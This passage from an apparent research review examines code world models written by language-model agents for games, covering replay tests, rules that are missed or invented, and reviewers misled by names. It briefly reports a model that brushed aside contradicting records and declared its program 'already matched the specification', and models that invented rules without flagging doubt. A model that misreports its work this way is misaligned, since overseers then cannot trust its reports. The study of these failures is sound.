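The main test in these systems is exact replay, which runs the recorded actions through the program and compares every predicted screen with the recorded one. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes it in detail. Write f₀, f₁, … for the recorded screens, a₁, a₂, … for the actions and g₁, g₂, … for the recorded status of the game (running, level completed or game over). The agent supplies a function I that builds the starting state, an engine E that applies an action, and a function D that draws a state. The test requires

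s₀ = I(f₀) and D(s₀) = f₀,

and then, for each recorded step t,

(s_t, h_t) = E(s_(t−1), a_t), with h_t = g_t and D(s_t) = f_t.

Here h_t is the status the program predicts. The screens must agree in all 4,096 cells, except that the program need not draw the final screen of a finished or lost level. The test also ignores any animation frames between two settled screens.

This is a demanding test of predictions, but it leaves the agent free to call things whatever it likes. The following program is an invented example for the corridor, with ACTION2 as the move to the right:

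```python
def world_model_engine(state, action):
    step = 1 if action["name"] == "ACTION2" else -1
    x, lives = state["x"] + step, state["lives"]
    if x == 4:                    # the enemy's square
        if lives == 0:
            return dict(state), "RUNNING"
        lives -= 1                # the enemy takes a life
    food = [f for f in state["food"] if f != x]
    status = "RUNNING" if food else "LEVEL_COMPLETED"
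    return {**state, "x": x, "lives": lives, "food": food}, status
```

The program labels the door an enemy, the key a life and the coins food. If the drawing function shows one yellow square for each life, every screen will be correct, including those after the key is gone. A planner that uses the program will also win, because the engine implements the true rule. This is an extreme text error, since all the program's predictions are right even though nearly every name is wrong.

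Lehrach and colleagues' tests would reject this program because they compare states field by field, and the recorded state contains "has_key". Exact replay compares only screens and statuses, so the agent may rename any state field except `level`, which the interface requires, as long as it does so throughout the program. The earlier argument that variable names don't affect behavioural scores therefore also applies here to the names of state fields.

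The labels can still cause trouble on the next level if the agent extends the program by reading its own code. Calling the yellow squares "lives" suggests that the game should end when they run out, so the agent might add that rule. Replay would reject the rule only if some recorded attempt had continued after the yellow squares were gone. Replay can test a prediction that came from a label only after the prediction is in the code, and only if the record covers it.

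Rodionov has the agent keep a description of the game in a separate file and tells it in one prompt that this description and the program "should stay aligned". In other prompts, Rodionov asks the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence does not require. But no verifier compares the description with the code, so the agent decides for itself whether they match.

The verifier does expose some gaps in the agent's understanding, because it prints a warning when the agent patches a screen by hand. The agent may do this when it cannot explain some detail of the screen, and it is prompted to treat every patch as a sign that it has missed a rule or misidentified an object. A warning can point to a bad label if the label has led to a wrong picture, but the corridor program above would produce no warnings.

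### Four versions of one agent

The July study tested which parts of the May system mattered. The textual version keeps only a written description of the game, although it can still run short scripts. The executable version must also maintain a program. A third version adds the prompts for simplification, and the verification version adds a fixed interface and the replay tests. Rodionov ran each version once on each of the 25 public games, with two models and two settings for how long the model reasons ("high" and "xhigh"). A later comparison covered only the textual and verification versions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and updated software.

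| Model and reasoning setting | Textual | Executable | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.34 | not run | not run | 98.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 95.97 | not run | not run | 98.77 |

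Verification performed best in every comparison, sometimes narrowly. In the main study, it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version. Its advantage can't be credited to replay alone, because this version also received templates and helper programs. GPT-5.5 did worse when it was required to produce a program without these aids than when it was allowed to keep notes. Using a stronger model or more reasoning often made more difference than the choice of version.

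Replay did not always stop the agent from pursuing a wrong idea. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 4.76 and left five levels unsolved, while the same version with the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100. Each game had only one run, so this may have been bad luck. In another run, which Rodionov excluded after a computer restarted, the agent spent 1,008 actions on the first level, which takes a person 61.

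By the end of July 2026, newer systems had largely overcome the spring failures on the public games. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification version scored 100 on ls20, cn04 and ka59 at both settings and completed all 183 public levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two other systems from that month, Tycho at 100.0 percent and Retrodict at 99.9. The Breakout episode is therefore not evidence of a limit on what current models can do. But these scores may not carry over to unseen games, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and its training data may have included them.

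High scores are good evidence that an agent predicted the games well enough to win efficiently, but weaker evidence that its labels were right. In the verification version, the planner can win with a program full of wrong names, as in the corridor. The textual version gives somewhat better evidence because its plans rest more directly on a description in words. A badly wrong description would probably have made it use more actions, and with GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest setting it finished every level with 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. The agent could still have planned from its reasoning or a short script and left an old mistake in the file. Rodionov released the complete run files, including the descriptions and programs, but scored only the play, not the accuracy of the names.

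### Testing a type by its effects

A label also groups objects, and a program can test the grouping without evaluating the word. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) does this in another agent for ARC-AGI-3. The agent keeps a description in ordinary language and a Python program, and it assigns every object on the screen to a type. It then counts what happens to objects of each type under each action and in each context.

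The games are deterministic, so if the same action has different effects on the same type in the same context, the system has missed some distinction. Let C(e) be the number of times effect e occurred, n the total number of observations and m the number of possible effects. With the simplest setting, the system estimates the probability of each effect and the remaining uncertainty as

q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n) and η = H(q) / log m,

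where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The value of η is 1 when all effects look equally likely, and it approaches 0 as one effect comes to dominate.

In the corridor, suppose the player has tried to enter cell 4 eight times over several attempts and got in four times. Then q is 5/10 for each outcome and η is 1. Suppose also that the yellow square was visible on all four successful tries and on none of the failed ones. If we group the tries by whether the square was visible, the observed outcome in each group has a probability of 5/6 and η falls to about 0.65. The yellow square clearly matters to entry, but the numbers are the same whether the program calls it a key or a life.

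Courtis and colleagues found that this bookkeeping helped. With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 78.40 percent on the public games and finished 20 of them. Without the counts, it scored 58.2 percent and finished 12. The model alone scored 1.5 percent.

Other runs required the program to keep each object type's rules in a separate class, a unit of code that holds the data and behaviour of one kind of object. Some of these runs became very hard to repair because the model had settled on the wrong types before it had much evidence. A wrong type that organises the whole program is much harder to fix than a wrong variable name. The written description helped because it could hold several explanations at once, along with rejected ones and open questions, while the program had to commit to one explanation.

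Courtis and colleagues' replay test is less strict about the screen than Rodionov's. It compares selected fields of objects that the agent's own code extracts from both the earlier and the later screen. In principle, if that code overlooks a shape or merges two objects, both sides of the comparison will contain the same mistake. They say only that a passing program is consistent with the observed transitions in those fields.

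### Swapping the names

Researchers can measure the influence of labels directly by changing the names before the model writes the program. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* reports such an experiment with Pinductor, a system that writes programs for environments in which the agent sees only part of the state. When the researchers replaced meaningful names of environments and objects with less informative ones, Pinductor's average reward fell across the MiniGrid tasks.

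POMDP Coder, an older system that also learns from the hidden states, lost less performance, and in some environments it did better without the meaningful names. The researchers suggest that the hidden states made names less necessary, and that removing suggestive names can remove a misleading expectation. With ten runs per condition and wide margins of error, some of the pattern may be chance. The swap also did not hide the source of the games, since 48 of Pinductor's 50 runs still mentioned MiniGrid by name.

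Class names made no clear difference in Block, a stacking game. The researchers asked for each program in a single attempt and compared it with the real environment in every state. With the original prompt, 36 percent of 50 programs were exactly right. With generic class names, 55 percent of 20 were, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers replaced the description of the game with a neutral sentence, only one program in ten was exactly right.

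The same researchers also showed a model only actions and the observations that followed, with no description or rewards, and asked what was going on. In the five MiniGrid tasks and Block it described the structure of the observations and the roles of the actions correctly in every run. It was less reliable about what the objects were:

| Environment | What the model made of the objects |
|---|---|
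| Corners | confused or swapped the agent and the goal in most runs |
| Four rooms | took the agent's marker for a fixed object, a door or a goal |
| Lava | called the lava unclear and never identified it as a hazard |
| Unlock | identified the key and the states of the door in most runs |
| MineSweeper | never identified the game; one guess was a card-matching game |

The failure to recognise lava is understandable, because nothing in the data showed that entering it was bad. In one MineSweeper run, the model guessed a card game even though the original class names were present. A model can therefore describe how observations change and still be wrong about what is changing, even when no rulebook or suggestive name misleads it.

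*When Names Disappear* (2025) tested whether models could predict the output of known programs when the correct output had changed. The models sometimes gave the old output, but did so much less often after the researchers disguised the variable names. The names seem to have helped the models recall memorised answers. A variable called `paddle` in an environment program might similarly prompt a model to recall Breakout, but the study did not test environment programs.

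Replacing familiar names with meaningless ones does not reliably solve the problem. *Lomekwi*, a test in which agents have to discover tools, gives its objects new labels in every episode so that models cannot rely on prior knowledge. *Lomekwi* (2026) reports that invented words such as "varmkey" led an Opus model to hallucinate a fantasy game with a "rune-sphere" and a "wardbane". The agents still solved 24 of 40 episodes, partly by brute force. Another set of labels was so hard to keep track of that the agents solved none of 40. These agents were acting directly rather than writing programs, but the results show that scrambling names may add new difficulties as well as remove old associations.

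None of these experiments gave a model plausible but false names, such as calling lava water, and then measured the errors in the environment program it wrote. The effect could be large in systems where the code reads the names. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) tells its model to generalise by checking the text of object names, such as their endings. In its version of the puzzle game Baba Is You, the object `rock_obj` is a rock and `rock_word` is a block with the word "rock" on it. A program might let the player push anything whose name ends in `_word`. If the environment then called the same block `rock_text`, the program would wrongly predict that the player can't push it.

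## Wrong programs that pass their tests

Rodionov's agent can check its program against the real game after every action. Most other systems test a code world model mainly before the planner uses it, on a small set of recorded games. The planner then relies on the model in situations that may not appear in those games.

The faults that such a test misses look different from one another to someone reading the code. An omitted rule leaves nothing to see, an invented rule looks like a fact about the game, and a wrong function can have the right name. Neither Lehrach and colleagues nor Aguilar Martín studied comments, so we can only infer what a reader would notice in most of these programs.

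### Perfect scores on five recorded games

Lehrach and colleagues gave the language model five recorded games and refined each program until it passed every test or they had made 500 calls to the model. They then measured accuracy on 10,000 new transitions from 100 games, in which each player either moved at random or used a planner with the true rules. All five programs for games without hidden information had perfect training scores. Four were also perfect on the new transitions, and the backgammon program got 99.93 percent of them right.

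Hidden information made this harder, and the researchers tried two versions. In one, the recorded games include everything hidden during play, such as the opponent's cards. In the other, the model gets only what one player saw and did. The table gives the inference accuracy, the share of tests in which the program's inferred history reproduces that player's observations and actions.

| Game | Hidden information revealed afterwards: training → test | Never revealed: training → test |
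|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.67 |
| Leduc poker | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| Quadranto | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Gin Rummy | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.06 → 0.10 |

The Bargaining programs fitted all five recorded games perfectly but failed a third of the new cases. Without the hidden information, there are no full states to compare, so the researchers had to drop the transition tests. They kept the test of imagined histories and added a run of random play to check that the program doesn't crash and the game ends within 1,000 steps. Many different programs can pass these tests on five games, and some of them fail on new ones.

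Match results would not have revealed the problem, because agents using these Bargaining programs still earned slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.03 points to 5.91 when moving first and 7.07 to 7.02 when moving second). The margin was much larger with programs written from fully revealed games (8.90 to 3.31 and 8.80 to 4.73), but someone who had only the weaker programs would have seen a perfect training score and a winning agent.

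Testing exposed the errors in the Gin Rummy programs. After 500 calls, the programs still predicted only 78 percent of training transitions and 75 percent of new ones correctly, even with the hidden cards revealed. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the multi-stage scoring at the end of a round caused the errors. Against a planner with the true rules, the agent crashed or attempted an illegal move in 94 percent of games, forfeiting them. It still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which forfeited almost every game.

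A program that gets most transitions right can still be useless for planning. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) compared each program's accuracy with the return of a planner using it, scaled so that random moves score 0 and a planner with the true environment scores 1. In a simplified monster-fighting game, a program that was 64 percent accurate scored −0.06, and only a fully accurate one scored 1. Returns also lagged behind accuracy across their 18 main environments unless the program was flawless. One frequent cause was a wrong prediction about when an episode ends. Endings, especially successful ones, are rare in the recorded data, so such an error barely lowers accuracy, but it keeps the planner from finding the reward.

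Outside games, *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes AI agents that built factory models in a ready-made simulator. One agent built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts. In every failed attempt, the model ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with reference models exposed all of these failures. In a separate case, comparing agent-built models of a welding workshop with a published model built by human experts exposed an error in the published one.

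### An omitted rule leaves no line to read

Aguilar Martín measured how a program that is missing a single rule can pass its tests. The game was a chess variant designed by Lehrach and colleagues, played on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves.

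Random players rarely get that far with unequal armies, so the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (about 2.5 percent). Planners protect their generals better, and the tiebreak decided about half of their games. Tests based on random play therefore rarely exercise a rule that often decides planners' games.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a rulebook that omitted the tiebreak. Each program had its own sample of 40 random games, which also served as its acceptance test. Ten samples included at least one game that ended by the tiebreak, and all ten of their programs failed because they predicted a draw where the record showed a win. The other ten samples had no such game. Nine of their programs passed, and the tenth failed because it got the basic rules wrong. All 20 programs written from the complete rulebook passed.

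The nine accepted programs then played 1,080 games against a planner with the true rules. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, they averaged 0.345, while that planner averaged 0.499 against itself. Other small mistakes may account for part of the 0.154 difference, since even the programs from the complete rulebook lost 0.024. Aguilar Martín therefore also tested a hand-written program that was exact except for the tiebreak, and it lost 0.091 per game. Accuracy hardly reflected the fault, since programs without the tiebreak were right about at least 98 percent of the states their own planner visited.

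The chance of missing a rule follows from the size of the sample. Let r be the probability that one random game reveals the rule, and N the number of independent games in the test. Each game fails to reveal it with probability 1 − r, so all of them fail with probability

P(miss) = (1 − r)^N.

For the tiebreak, r = 0.0253 and N = 40, which gives 0.9747^40, or about 0.36. More games help, but slowly:

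| Random games in the test | Chance that none reveals the tiebreak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.006 |

Only new games count towards N, so checking every revision against the same 40 games doesn't increase it. Aguilar Martín calculates the expected harm by multiplying the miss probability by the points lost in play. The hand-written program lost 0.36 of a point per game, so the expected harm is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.03 of a point per game.

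Few rules are both this rare and this important. Aguilar Martín tried adding several rules to Connect Four, and those that strongly affected the planner's results also decided at least 12 percent of random games. There is less than a 1 percent chance that 40 games would all miss a rule that common. Random play would also soon expose the missing line in the corridor program, because the player can't reach the coin in cell 5 without passing the door, and the recorded state would then show that the key was gone. On small games with complete rulebooks, Aguilar Martín found no program that passed the test but was clearly wrong in the states the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable states found no error that could affect the planner.

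To a reader, the end of the faulty chess program might look like this invented version:

```python
def returns(state):
    """Return the final score of each player."""
    if state["captured"] == "general_1":
        return [1.0, -1.0]
    if state["captured"] == "general_0":
        return [-1.0, 1.0]
    return [0.0, 0.0]        # move limit reached: a draw
```

The comment correctly describes the line beside it, and both follow the rulebook the model received. The comment and the code share an error, but the usual check of comparing the comment with the rulebook doesn't reveal it, because the rulebook also omits the tiebreak. In the corridor example, the comment about the key at least marked where a line was missing. Nothing marks the omission here, so a reader would have to know about the tiebreak from another source.

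Aguilar Martín ran 120 attempts that showed the model new games in every round of refinement, but none of the resulting programs included the tiebreak. The error messages in those runs had cut off the expected values, which might have explained the failure, so Aguilar Martín restored them and ran 12 more attempts. The model still never added the tiebreak, although in nine of them it fixed everything else. When the rulebook included the tiebreak, the model implemented it correctly on the first attempt.

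In one of two small trials with Claude Sonnet, the model discussed the recorded games that contradicted its program and concluded that its draw "already matched the specification". One would expect this if the model mainly translates the rulebook into code. Apart from a few such trials, the experiments used GPT-5 models, and Aguilar Martín acknowledges that stronger models may do better.

### An invented rule reads as knowledge

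A model may also supply a rule nobody gave it. Trike is a board game from 2020 in which two players share a pawn. A player puts a disc on an empty cell in line with the pawn and moves the pawn onto it, and the game ends when the pawn is surrounded. Aguilar Martín asked the model for the rules and allowed it to decline, and it declined all five parts of the question. When it was asked instead to write the program from recorded games alone, it produced definite but wrong mechanics, and all five attempts failed the test.

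The form of the request may explain the difference. A model can answer a question in ordinary language with "I do not reliably know", but a program needs a working body for every function. The model could have put its doubts in a comment, though the task did not require it. The test caught the error in Trike because wrong movement rules show up in nearly every game. Someone reading only the code would have found a complete set of rules and no sign that the model had declined to state them.

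Invented rules can go undetected when they apply only to situations missing from the recorded data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a sequel published in August, moved from board games to simple physics. Its tasks include a cart on a track with a wall, a pendulum with a stop, and a point moving in a plane with patches that freeze it in place. The description given to the model omits the wall, stop or patches, so the model can learn about them only from recorded movements.

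The results were much better for barriers on a line than for the tiebreak. When a recording included a contact with the wall or stop, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, so the failure to learn from examples is not general. When no recording included a contact, every program omitted the barrier and still passed its test. The planner then planned to coast through to the reward on the other side, but ended up pressed against the wall in every episode.

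But five programs, four from GPT-5 models and one from Claude, contained a stop that the model had made up and that the recordings could not refute. Three of the four GPT-5 programs also passed a second test on independent data. In such a program, a reader might find a line like this invented one:

```python
X_MIN = -9.0      # left end of the track
```

The code doesn't show whether −9 was guessed or measured. The name is sensible, the comment agrees with the number, and the program does stop the cart at −9, so a reader could take the line as a finding about the track. The reader would have to drive the real cart past −9 to find out otherwise.

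In 156 attempts with recorded contacts, no program correctly described a blocked region in the plane. Most often, the model replaced a disc or a square with a threshold on a single coordinate, such as treating everything to the right of some line as blocked. Yet the contacts ruled out any straight-line boundary in all 20 disc samples that Aguilar Martín analysed. With the best coverage, a least-squares fit in three lines of code, which finds the circle closest to the recorded points, recovered the disc from every sample, while the model recovered it from none. When Aguilar Martín told the model the region's shape and location, it worked out the one missing number in all 20 attempts.

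A threshold that contradicts the recorded contacts should fail a strict test. But when the region was shaped like an endless band, 19 of 20 programs from the larger model passed their test, a second independent test and a separate probe, even though they did not describe the band. The point freezes just before it would enter, so no recording includes a position inside the band. If the point also can't jump across, a program that blocks everything beyond the near edge will make the same predictions as one with a narrow band. Aguilar Martín proves that errors confined to places the system cannot reach do not affect the planner. Such errors can still mislead someone who reads the code to learn where the region lies, or a programmer who copies the rule into a version of the task where the point starts on the far side.

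### A wrong function under a correct name

The interface requires functions named `observation` and `infer_states`, so every program for a game with hidden information has them, whether or not they work. A transition test never calls either function.

Aguilar Martín explains why more transitions would not help. Each record has the form (s, a, s′, u), where s is the full state, a the action, s′ the next state and u the reward. It does not include what each player can see. Two games can have identical transitions and rewards but hide different information from the players, so a program for one will pass every transition test for the other.

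Masked tic-tac-toe follows the normal rules, except that neither player can ever see the centre cell. Given the complete rulebook, a language model wrote a program that was perfect on every measure. When Aguilar Martín removed the sentence about the centre cell, the program it wrote still got every transition right, but its `observation` function showed the centre cell. That function returned the correct view in only 2 percent of cases, and `infer_states` returned the correct set of possible states in 18 percent. Anyone who had not read the missing sentence would find the name `observation` accurate and the code reasonable.

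A separate test of these two functions exposes that error, but such a test can miss errors too. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon by hand to show this. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. For eight rounds, the players take turns choosing between two actions, one of which loses immediately. The safe action depends on the mover's type and the step number, so a player who knows their own type can always survive, and an opponent can work out that type from a single move. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player wins if only they guess correctly.

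Two random players must make 16 correct choices between them to reach the final round, which happens in one game in 65,536. Aguilar Martín wrote a version of `infer_states` that is correct until the final round, where it reverses the opponent's type. The test compared its output with the correct answer 8,156 times over 2,000 random games and found no mismatch. By the formula for missed rules, the probability that none of 2,000 random games reaches the final round is 0.97. The planner reaches that round in every game, and with the faulty function it lost all 1,200 games against an opponent using the correct one. When both players used the correct function, every game was a draw.

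Two other checks caught the fault:

- **A game by a planner.** Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game in which a planner used the true rules. This game reached the final round, and the test found four mismatches in 8,190 comparisons. The planner must not use the program under test, which could steer it away from its own errors.
- **A search of the true game.** A second procedure explored the states of the real game, deepest first, and compared the function's answers at each one. It found the fault at the 17th state, after 34 comparisons. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game and leaves only one branch. In most games the number of branches can grow exponentially.

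Both checks need access to the true game, which the researcher had. A passing result also supports a limited conclusion about the program. Suppose the program is finished before the test games are drawn, and the test compares every answer in the states it reaches. If the program then passes N games, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that a new game of the same kind runs into an error with probability at most

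ln(1/δ) / N.

If a program passes 2,000 test games, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate in games of the same kind is at most 0.15 percent. This limit may not hold for other kinds of games. Random games reach Beacon's error in far fewer than 0.15 percent of cases, but a competent player reaches it every time. If each test game had an even chance of coming from the trusted planner, a pass would limit the error rate in that planner's games to 0.3 percent. This guarantee is weaker if the model has already refined its program on the test games.

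Beacon's fault is artificial, and a reader of the function would probably wonder why it reverses its answer in the last round. The game is therefore evidence that a test can miss such a fault, but not that a careful reader would. Aguilar Martín also had a language model write one program for a shorter version of Beacon without the rule that makes types inferable. The program passed the transition test, but its `infer_states` was wrong in every case. The mistake came from an incomplete description, as in masked tic-tac-toe, rather than from a planted line.

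Consistent renaming leaves a program's behaviour unchanged only if different things keep different names. One problem in these experiments came from a name clash, caused by a name the researcher had chosen. The interface originally specified `infer_states(observation, player)`. Inside that function, the argument `observation` hid the function `observation`, so when the model's code tried to use the function, Python tried to call a list and stopped with an error. This happened in three games, and Aguilar Martín at first blamed the model. The errors disappeared once the argument was renamed `obs` and the prompt warned against reusing function names.

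### Mismatches in published programs

The two bargaining programs that Lehrach and colleagues print contain several mismatches besides the false docstring and the loose comment on agreeing to an offer. In the bargaining game, two players divide a pool of three kinds of goods, and each player has private values for the goods. One program was written from fully revealed games and the other from games in which the opponent's values were never revealed.

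The program from revealed games has to imagine what the opponent's values might be. A comment explains that it must sample them randomly "to create a possible history". The line below draws each value independently:

```python
opponent_values = {item: random.randint(0, MAX_ITEM_VALUE) for item in ITEMS}
```

`MAX_ITEM_VALUE` is 10, so the line can produce 1,331 combinations of values for the three kinds of item. The same program lists the deals that can occur, and in almost all of them each player's values for the whole pool add up to 10. For a pool with one item of the first kind and two of each of the others, only 21 of the 1,331 combinations meet this condition. The history that the comment calls possible is therefore usually impossible according to the program's list. The values that the line produces for the opponent in that pool add up to 25 on average, instead of 10.

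The test of imagined histories cannot detect this fault, because `apply_action` stores whatever deal it receives. Lehrach and colleagues argue that once an inference function passes all its tests, its histories are possible given the player's observations. To support that conclusion, a further test would have to check that every imagined move, including the deal, is legal. It is unclear how much the fault affects play, since agents with programs of this kind did well at Bargaining and the printed program may not be one that those agents used.

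The other program fixes the opponent's values at 3, 3 and 4. These add up to 10 only for a pool with one item of each kind, but every pool on the first program's list has at least five items, so the planner's calculations assume an opponent that cannot occur. The opponent's values were hidden from the model, but the record included the player's own values, which presumably followed the same pattern.

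Further up, a comment describes a set of "possible game scenarios". The code beneath it generates 20 random deals with no value above 6, although the real deals include values of 8 and 10. A planner in the middle of a game rarely needs this list because the deal has already happened. The list matters more when Lehrach and colleagues choose between programs, because their agents play each other inside one of the programs instead of the real game. If they used this program, the agents would be competing over invented deals.

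The two programs also handle the turn limit differently. In the first, the last offer becomes a forced agreement worth nothing. The second has a branch for games that end in an agreement the player never made. A comment there describes the opponent's offer as one "which I would have implicitly agreed to", and the code adds an "agrees" move by the player to the imagined history, although the record contains no such move. If the first program is right about the game, the model had noticed the effect of the turn limit and invented a decision to account for it, in a comment that reads like an explanation of a rule.

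The first program's scoring heuristic also has a branch for a case that never arises, in which a player made the last offer and it is that player's turn again. According to the comment, the opponent has implicitly rejected the offer, but the turn comes back only after the opponent has made an offer. The branch does no harm, though it could convince a reader that players may pass.

Two printed programs are too few for an estimate of how common such mismatches are.

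Aguilar Martín's exhaustive check of tic-tac-toe found one more mismatch, in a program that had passed its test. `legal_actions` gave the wrong result for 880 finished positions because the model had left out the check for whether the game was over. The planner never calls the function on a finished game, so its play was unaffected. But a programmer who relied on the function's name and took an empty list to mean that the game had ended would get the wrong answer.

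## How human and machine reviewers are misled

Tests can miss a fault, so a developer may also read a code world model, or ask a language model to read it, before letting a planner use it. No one appears to have tested such reviewers on environment programs. But researchers have given people and models other short programs with misleading names, vague comments or false assertions, and recorded their mistakes.

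### Reading from names

A reader can work through code from the bottom up, following each statement and tracking the values, or from the top down, guessing from the names what a function does and then looking for signs that the guess is right. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) credits the top-down account to the researcher Brooks and cites fieldwork in which experienced developers preferred to rely on names rather than comments. Top-down reading saves time because someone who already expects a function to move the player can skim the lines that do it.

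In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson watched nine professional developers work out what six Java methods did. The methods came from widely used libraries, and the researchers hid each method's name. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others began with single letters (a, b, c and so on), gave an answer, and then saw the original names in two stages.

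The original names clearly helped with three of the methods. Readers who had them took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a method that reverses part of an array, while readers who started with letters in place of the names took 7 to 19 minutes. A "-1" in the code shows that this method leaves out the end position, but everyone who started with letters overlooked this until they saw the parameter `endIndexExclusive`. For a fourth method, which repeats a piece of text, the readers with letters all looked up a library function that the code calls, while the readers with names felt no need to and still got the right answer.

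The names did harm in the other two methods. The method `replaceChars` replaces each character listed in its `searchChars` parameter with the character at the same position in its `replaceChars` parameter. Three of the four readers who had these names from the start quickly decided that the method replaced one piece of text with another, and only one of them changed his answer after reading further. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable whose name suggests a target string holds a length. One reader with the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who started with letters instead of names got both methods right.

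Those readers saw the original names only after working on the code without them, which may have protected the readers from being misled. With about four people in each group, a couple of different answers would have changed the result. Still, Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen these methods for their bad names, and were surprised to find problems in half of them.

### Students and false names

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, made code misleading on purpose. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 questions each. Each question showed a Python or JavaScript function and an input, and asked for the exact output. The functions originally had fewer than 15 lines, and the students could not run them. Some students saw the original variable names, some saw meaningless ones, and some saw names taken from unrelated code.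 For example, a function that computes a Fibonacci-like sequence became `smoothArea`. (Other versions scrambled the order of the code as well.)

| Names in the code | All correct answers | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% of 131 | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Meaningless | 38.7% of 106 | 52.5% | 21.3% |
| Misleading | 38.0% of 121 | 50.0% | 26.2% |

The overall differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they go in opposite directions in the two languages. If anything, the comparison should have exaggerated the harm from misleading variable names, because the misleading version also gave the function a false name, while the version with original variable names called it `myFunct`.

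Response times are clearer evidence that the false names mattered. In most versions, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, presumably because fluent readers were both quick and accurate. With misleading names, correct answers were slower than wrong ones in both languages. Nguyen and colleagues think that quick readers trusted the names while slower ones traced the values. But the students chose their own pace, so the slow readers may have differed in other ways. Also, with misleading names in JavaScript, half of the answers in the slow group were right, but almost none in the slowest group were.

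Some readers may also have noticed that the names made no sense and become more careful. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) broke down the same answers by experience. Beginners' scores fell from 34.2 percent with the original names to 26.3 percent with the misleading ones, while the most experienced students' scores rose from 40.5 to 55.6 percent. These groups were small, and all the participants were undergraduates.

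A name like `smoothArea` on a function that adds up integers is easy to distrust. The comment about the key in the faulty corridor program fits the surrounding code and the rulebook, so a reader has much less reason to question it.

### Judging what a model wrote

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, July 2026) is the human study closest to reviewing an environment program. Its participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. They saw up to ten short functions, each with a docstring and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. The participants had to decide whether each assertion correctly described the function's results, assuming the function itself was right.

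Participants recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. They did worst on an incorrect assertion for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would fail on some correct results. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

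These figures show how little a reviewer's approval is worth in this setting. Participants accepted 73.9 percent of correct assertions and 51.0 percent of incorrect ones, so approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by

P(accept | correct) / P(accept | incorrect) = 0.739 / 0.510 ≈ 1.45.

If half of the assertions in a batch are correct, about 59 percent of the ones a reviewer accepts will be correct. The reviewer's confidence is almost no help in telling which ones those are. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes a measure of how deceptive code is, based on the gap between how well people think they understand it and how well they actually do. Here that gap was wide for the incorrect assertions.

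Most participants also saw a comment explaining the assertion. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, some left out a condition, some added one that was not there, and some did both. Kaufman and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. Comments that left out a condition led to significantly lower accuracy than exact ones. Accuracy was 54.3 percent with these incomplete comments and 62.7 percent with no comment, although that difference may be due to chance. The incomplete comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25.

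The comment in the corridor program has the opposite fault, because it describes a condition the code lacks. Kaufman and colleagues included comments of this kind but don't report that they significantly reduced accuracy. Their study is good evidence that people miss errors in plausible code and that comments don't reliably help, but not that an error is harder to spot when a comment masks it than when there is no comment.

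Ten more developers thought aloud while judging five functions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the docstring or comment first and then looked for confirmation in the code. Many compared the text with the code one condition at a time, which worked well when a condition was plainly missing. They mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had, and only occasionally to test an assertion that looked right. When they relied on intuition, they answered wrongly in 7 of 12 cases.

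Participants who caught an incorrect assertion also took longer, spending 123 seconds on average compared with 97 for those who accepted it. Experience with programming, Python or language models did not predict who would do well. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a reviewer who rarely sees errors may be even less inclined to look for them.

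### Language models as judges

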